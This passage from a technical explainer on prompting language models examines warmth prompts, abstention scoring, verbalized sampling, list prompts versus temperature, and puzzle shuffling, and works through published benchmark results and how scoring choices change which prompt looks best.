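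The 11-point drop on TriviaQA is harder to interpret. The grading program accepted only exact matches with a reference answer, so a friendly rewording of a correct answer could count as wrong. The extreme prompt produced more empathetic responses than the global warmth prompt on a counseling test but lowered TriviaQA accuracy by only 1.2 points, so warmth itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The global warmth prompt also included an instruction to write informally with conversational asides, which is more likely than warmth to change the form of a short answer.

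On GSM8K, by contrast, global warmth raised Llama's accuracy from 39.0% to 64.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long, detailed prompt helped the model organize its reasoning. But the 39.0% baseline is very low, since the same model solved about 86% of GSM8K in Cheng and colleagues' experiment when told to reason step by step. A GSM8K input printed in Shi and colleagues' paper asks for a structured reply with a bare number as the final answer, which may have led Llama to write out less of its working. Adding an unrelated emotional sentence to 200 of the questions also raised its accuracy, from 44% to 55%. Almost any change that got Llama to write more might have helped, so the gain is weak evidence for warmth.

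Global warmth clearly hurt Llama on medical questions. Its accuracy fell by 12 points on MedQA and halved on a test of medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Small differences in the table are less reliable, because Llama's MedQA score before any further training is 55% in the table but 59% elsewhere in the paper, apparently with the same minimal prompt.

Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on warm conversations, which changes the weights rather than the prompt. Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 39% to 25% after training on ordinary conversations without added warmth, but was 41% after training on warm versions. These results reflect the choice of training data and don't show how a warm system prompt would affect accuracy.

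### When declining to answer pays

When a test is scored by accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so guessing can't lower a model's score. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, and declining to answer earns none.

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected score for answering is:

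p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, p, is higher than the threshold, t. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, 0.75 to three points and 0.9 to nine. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

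A prompt can state the same rule by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points. How well the rule works depends on how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's models of 2024 consistently overstated their confidence. If a model estimates its chance of being right at 80% but the true figure is 60%, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

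### How the score decides which prompt is best

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 50 right and 50 wrong. With a mild instruction to decline when unsure, it gets 45 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 40. With a strict instruction, it gets 30 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 65. The table scores these invented results in five ways.

| Measure | No instruction | Mild | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
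| Accuracy | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 50% | 75% | 86% |
| SimpleQA F-score | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Total points, wrong answer costs 1 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Total points, wrong answer costs 3 | −100 | 0 | 15 |

The model has the same factual knowledge in all three columns, but it scores best on accuracy with no instruction, on the F-score and the one-point penalty with the mild instruction, and on the other two measures with the strict instruction.

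The mild instruction reduced the number of right answers by 5 and the number of wrong answers by 35, so it raises the total score whenever a wrong answer loses more than one seventh of a point. Someone who can easily check each answer may prefer to see all 50 right ones, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them will usually prefer the mild or strict instruction.

Accuracy when attempted is easy to inflate, because a model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 100%. The F-score, which Haas and colleagues also use for SimpleQA Verified, guards against this by taking the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy when attempted. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, it simplifies to:

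F = 2c / (1 + a)

For the mild instruction, this is 0.90/1.60, or 0.56. The model that answers a single question would score only 0.02.

The F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. Declining one more question lowers the denominator slightly but gives up a chance of a right answer, so it raises the score only if that chance is below F/2, where F is the model's current F-score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score when Haas and colleagues released their test, 55.6%, so it could have gained only by declining questions it had less than a 28% chance of getting right. Since F can't exceed 1, this break-even point is never above 50%. A developer who tunes an abstention prompt to maximize the F-score will therefore get a model that often answers when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

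The choice of score also changes how real models rank. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.38 against 0.35, but GPT-4o almost always answered, while Claude often declined. If one point were added for each correct answer and subtracted for each wrong one, GPT-4o would total −23 points per 100 questions and Claude −7. This comparison is between models, but if two prompts produced these same results from one model, the choice of score would also determine which prompt ranked higher.

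A useful abstention prompt must also make the model decline mainly questions it would have got wrong. In the example, the model would have got only 5 of the 40 declined questions right, or 12.5%, compared with 50% on the whole test. If it had declined 40 questions at random, it would have got about 30 of the other 60 right. Accuracy when attempted would have stayed at 50%, and the F-score would have fallen to 0.38. An experimenter can check this by running the same questions with and without the instruction, then looking up how the model answered the declined questions when it didn't have the instruction.

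Abstention prompts also make grading harder, because models often hedge instead of declining. To find weaknesses in the SimpleQA grader, Haas and colleagues had it grade each response ten times at a temperature of 2.0 and read the responses on which its grades disagreed most. Recurring problems included soft refusals and claims that the information was hard to find. One response said that a television series didn't give the exact number of years a character had worked in a department, but that it was clearly a long time. An abstention prompt is likely to produce more responses like this. Asking the model to reply with exactly "I don't know" when it declines would make abstentions easier to grade.

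## Prompts that ask for several answers at once

A prompt can ask a model for several answers in one response, which gives some variety even when the user can't change the temperature. This works well for questions with many right answers. For questions with only one right answer, asking for a list doesn't clearly improve accuracy, and picking an answer from the list at random probably lowers it.

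### How verbalized sampling works

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a prompt that tells the model to sample five responses at random from everything it might say and to write each with a numerical probability. The user can then keep the whole list or have a program draw one response from it.

In one example, a model gave five jokes about coffee probabilities of 0.15, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06. These add up to only 0.47, so a program that uses them to pick a joke at random must first divide each by 0.47. It would then pick the first joke 32% of the time and the last 13% of the time. The model writes these numbers as ordinary text, so they are separate from the probabilities in the temperature formula and may not match them.

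A prompt can include a probability limit that works a little like a temperature setting. Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for responses with probabilities below a stated limit, and its poems, stories and jokes became more varied as they lowered the limit from 1 to 0.001. On a factual question, a low limit would instruct the model to leave out high-probability answers, which usually include its best one.

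### Why a list might add variety that temperature doesn't

Chat models often give the same answer when a prompt is repeated. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet 500 times to name a US state, it answered California about 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest. If each state were a single token, doubling the temperature would lower California's share only to about 79%, and most other states would still hardly ever appear.

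They trace this repetition to the human ratings that developers use in training. In 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct, people tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful. Typicality was measured by the probability that a base model, which hasn't had this later training, assigned to the text. According to their derivation, training on such ratings raises the original probability of each equally good response to a power γ above 1 and then rescales the results. For one-token answers, this is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ.

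Raising the temperature could in principle undo this, but it also produces nonsense tokens in longer answers. Asking for a list avoids that problem because a model can give its most likely response and still produce variety. The most typical answer to "name a state" is California, but the most typical list of states contains many states. Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. They found that asking for several poems at once gave a better balance of variety and quality than asking for one at a time, and that raising the temperature as well added more variety.

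The argument applies only when many responses are equally good. If a question has one right answer, there is no reason to want the model to give probability to wrong ones.

### Questions with many right answers

Zhang and colleagues measured how much correctness fell on 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 right answers. They collected 100 answers per question from each of eight models. The list prompts asked for 20 answers at a time. In the table, coverage is the share of the known right answers that appeared at least once, and precision is the share of responses that were right.

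| Prompt | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 10% | 100% |
| "Another one", repeated in one conversation | 51% | 96% |
| Plain list | 64% | 96% |
| List with probabilities (verbalized sampling) | 67% | 96% |

About 4% of answers were wrong under verbalized sampling, compared with practically none when the models gave one answer per request. That loss of accuracy is small given that coverage was nearly seven times as high, but these questions needed no reasoning or specialist knowledge, and the loss might be larger on harder ones.

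Nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The stated probabilities added three points of coverage and left precision unchanged.

Longer lists can also lower quality. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended user requests, asking for one answer, two answers or all possible answers at a time. For a model picked at random from 18 open-weight models, the number of distinct answers rose from 13.7 when asked for one at a time to 18.3 for two and 27.8 for all. Average quality, rated from 1 to 10 by a scoring model, fell from 4.9 to 4.5 and 3.7. Later answers in a list tended to be worse. These scores measure the quality of answers to open-ended requests, not factual accuracy, but they are a reason to keep lists short.

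### The check on factual accuracy

Zhang and colleagues state that their method improves variety "without sacrificing factual accuracy". Their evidence is a test on 300 of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, which their appendix reports under commonsense reasoning. Nine models gave five answers to each question, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

The published averages appear to leave out one model, Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.1% with verbalized sampling. The table gives averages recalculated from all nine models' results. The first column counts only the answer with the highest stated probability, or the first answer if none was stated. The second counts a question as solved if any of the five answers was right.

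| Prompt | Top answer right | Any of five right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| One answer, step by step | 35.6% | 49.7% |
| Plain list | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Verbalized sampling | 33.4% | 45.4% |
| Verbalized sampling, step by step | 36.5% | 49.9% |

Verbalized sampling scored 1.3 points higher than asking for one answer. The standard error of that gain is about 0.9 points, judging by the spread across the nine models, so the gain could be noise, but a loss of more than a point looks unlikely. Results for single models are much less precise. By Wang's rule of thumb, any difference below about five points could be noise on 300 questions at about 33% accuracy, and that includes the fall for Qwen3-235B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a bigger difference than asking for probabilities.

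The test therefore supports the claim for someone who takes the top answer from the list. But that person gets little variety, since the top answer is likely to be much the same each time. Someone using the method in place of a higher temperature would draw an answer at random from the list, and Zhang and colleagues didn't score answers drawn that way.

Suppose a model gives five answers to each of 100 questions, with a probability for each answer. Its top answer is right on 33 questions, and exactly one of the other four is right on another 12. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally, an answer drawn using those probabilities will be right on about 18 questions. If it gives the top answer 0.9, the drawn answer will be right on about 30. Drawing from the five with equal chances would give 9. All three are below the 33 from always taking the top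 answer, and the size of the drop depends on probabilities that the model generates as it writes.

The same researchers also report better results on math, but in small models trained on the generated problems. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 competition problems under each prompt, another model solved them, and the researchers trained three small models on the solutions. The small models averaged 36.1% on three math tests when the problems came from verbalized sampling, compared with 30.6% when the problems were requested one at a time and 32.8% without the training. The gain suggests that more varied problems make better training data, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 or Gemini solves more problems when a user asks for several answers.

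### Several solutions to one math problem

In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) tested lists on GSM8K without stated probabilities. They compared three ways of getting several solutions from five Qwen3 models at a temperature of 0.6. The first drew five independent responses. The second asked for several different solutions in one response and let the model decide how many. The third asked for one solution at a time and showed the model those it had already given. The table gives the average accuracy of the solutions in percent.

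| Model | Independent | Listed | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94 | 92 | 73 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92 | 90 | 89 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89 | 73 | 87 |

With every model, independent responses were the most accurate or tied for most accurate. Most of the losses were small, but Qwen3-14B lost 21 points when it was given its earlier solutions, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 16 when it wrote its solutions as a list. Troshin and colleagues suggest that failures to extract the answer explain part of the loss. Missing solution tags can't explain the drop for Qwen3-14B, because the extraction program found an average of 4.96 of its five solutions. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the program found an average of only 2.27 per list, but the model was allowed to write fewer than five.

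The listed and one-at-a-time solutions used more varied wording than independent responses and, in every case, more varied calculation steps. But the share of problems with at least one right solution was highest for independent responses with all five models. With Qwen3-4B, for example, it was 95% for independent responses, 91% for lists and 90% for one-at-a-time solutions. Lists were at a disadvantage because they contained fewer solutions, but the one-at-a-time method usually produced about as many as independent sampling.

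When a model lists several solutions in one response, they probably share mistakes. With built-in reasoning on, the model writes one chain of thought before all of the solutions, so if it misreads the problem while reasoning, every solution may repeat the error. Five matching answers in one response are therefore much weaker evidence that the answer is correct than five matching answers from separate requests, and a majority vote over them corrects fewer errors.

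### Puzzles with several right solutions

Some reasoning problems have more than one right solution, so researchers can use them to measure variety and correctness together. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tested six open-weight models on two kinds of logic puzzle with two to six known solutions. It measured validity, the share of responses with a complete and correct solution, and breadth, which is 100% when the valid responses are spread evenly over all the solutions.

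The models usually returned the same solution, often the one that a simple search through the possibilities would reach first. This suggests a different remedy, which is to vary how the prompt presents the puzzle. Hou and Tang shuffled the facts and relabelled the values before each request, then translated the answers back. On the 24 abstract puzzles with six solutions, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's breadth from 41% to 77%, while validity fell from 98% to 97%.

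They also tested the full form of verbalized sampling, which draws one of five candidates in proportion to its stated probability. Shuffling gave 23 to 25 points more breadth than this method on the abstract puzzles with all three models tested. On ZebraLogic, the puzzles in ordinary language, shuffling gave 26 points more with Qwen3-1.7B and 17 more with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, but the difference was within noise with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

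An audit of the ZebraLogic comparison estimated that the grading program misread answers more often under verbalized sampling than under shuffling, by 2.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.9 for OLMo, 18.6 for gpt-oss-20b and 19.5 for gpt-oss-120b. The program has many more chances to pick out the wrong text when a response contains five complete grids and five probabilities. The gpt-oss results are hard to interpret with differences of nearly 20 points in grading errors. Reading a sample of responses by hand is a useful check before trusting the accuracy score of any multi-answer prompt.

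Asking for a full list can also make the reasoning worse. When Hou and Tang told models to list every solution and then choose one at random, OLMo's breadth rose by 24 points but its validity fell by 20.5 points. Gpt-oss-20b gained 22 points of breadth and lost little validity, while Qwen3-1.7B became less varied. Telling models only to choose a solution at random raised or lowered breadth by at most 3 points on the abstract puzzles, and raised it by 1 to 5 points on ZebraLogic.

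Raising the temperature worked poorly on these puzzles too. An increase of 0.25 added only 2 to 7 points of breadth. An increase of 0.5 cut validity by 87 points for OLMo and 91 for gpt-oss-20b, but left Qwen3-1.7B's validity unchanged. A collapse is expected for the first two models because they went from 1.0 to 1.5 with no truncation, while Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.6 to 1.1 and sampled only from its 20 most probable tokens. With min-p truncation, the temperature could be raised by at least 0.5 on the abstract puzzles without validity collapsing in any of the three models, but shuffling still gave 27 to 34 points more breadth.

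### When a list can replace a temperature setting

Asking for a list can replace raising the temperature when the user wants many different right answers, such as examples, names or practice problems. It also works on OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from a family that rejects custom temperatures. When Zhang and colleagues asked o3 for one answer at a time in the 40-question test, it covered 11% of the right answers. It covered 70% with a plain list and 71% with verbalized sampling, which adds a probability to each answer, and precision was 98% for both. A plain list is simpler to read and nearly as good, so the probabilities are worth adding mainly when a program has to draw one answer with unequal chances.

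For a math problem or a factual question with one right answer, asking for one answer works better than asking for several. A low temperature makes the model return its most likely answer more consistently, and no list prompt has the same effect. Taking the top answer from a list comes closest, but on SimpleQA it had no clear advantage over asking the question directly.

Users who want several answers to compare, vote on or check can send the same question in separate requests, so that a mistake in one answer doesn't carry over to the next. The answers can differ even if the model's temperature is fixed, because the model still samples. If the problem has several valid solutions, shuffling the order of the facts or options between requests may add more variety than asking for a list of answers in one request.

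Stored memories can make answers from separate conversations less independent. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six models each open-ended question ten times at a temperature of 1. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol gave 3.7 distinct answers on average without memory, and 2.2 to 2.8 when one of five memory systems added details from the user's past conversations. The test didn't measure correctness, but someone who repeats a question to see whether the answer changes should turn memory off first.
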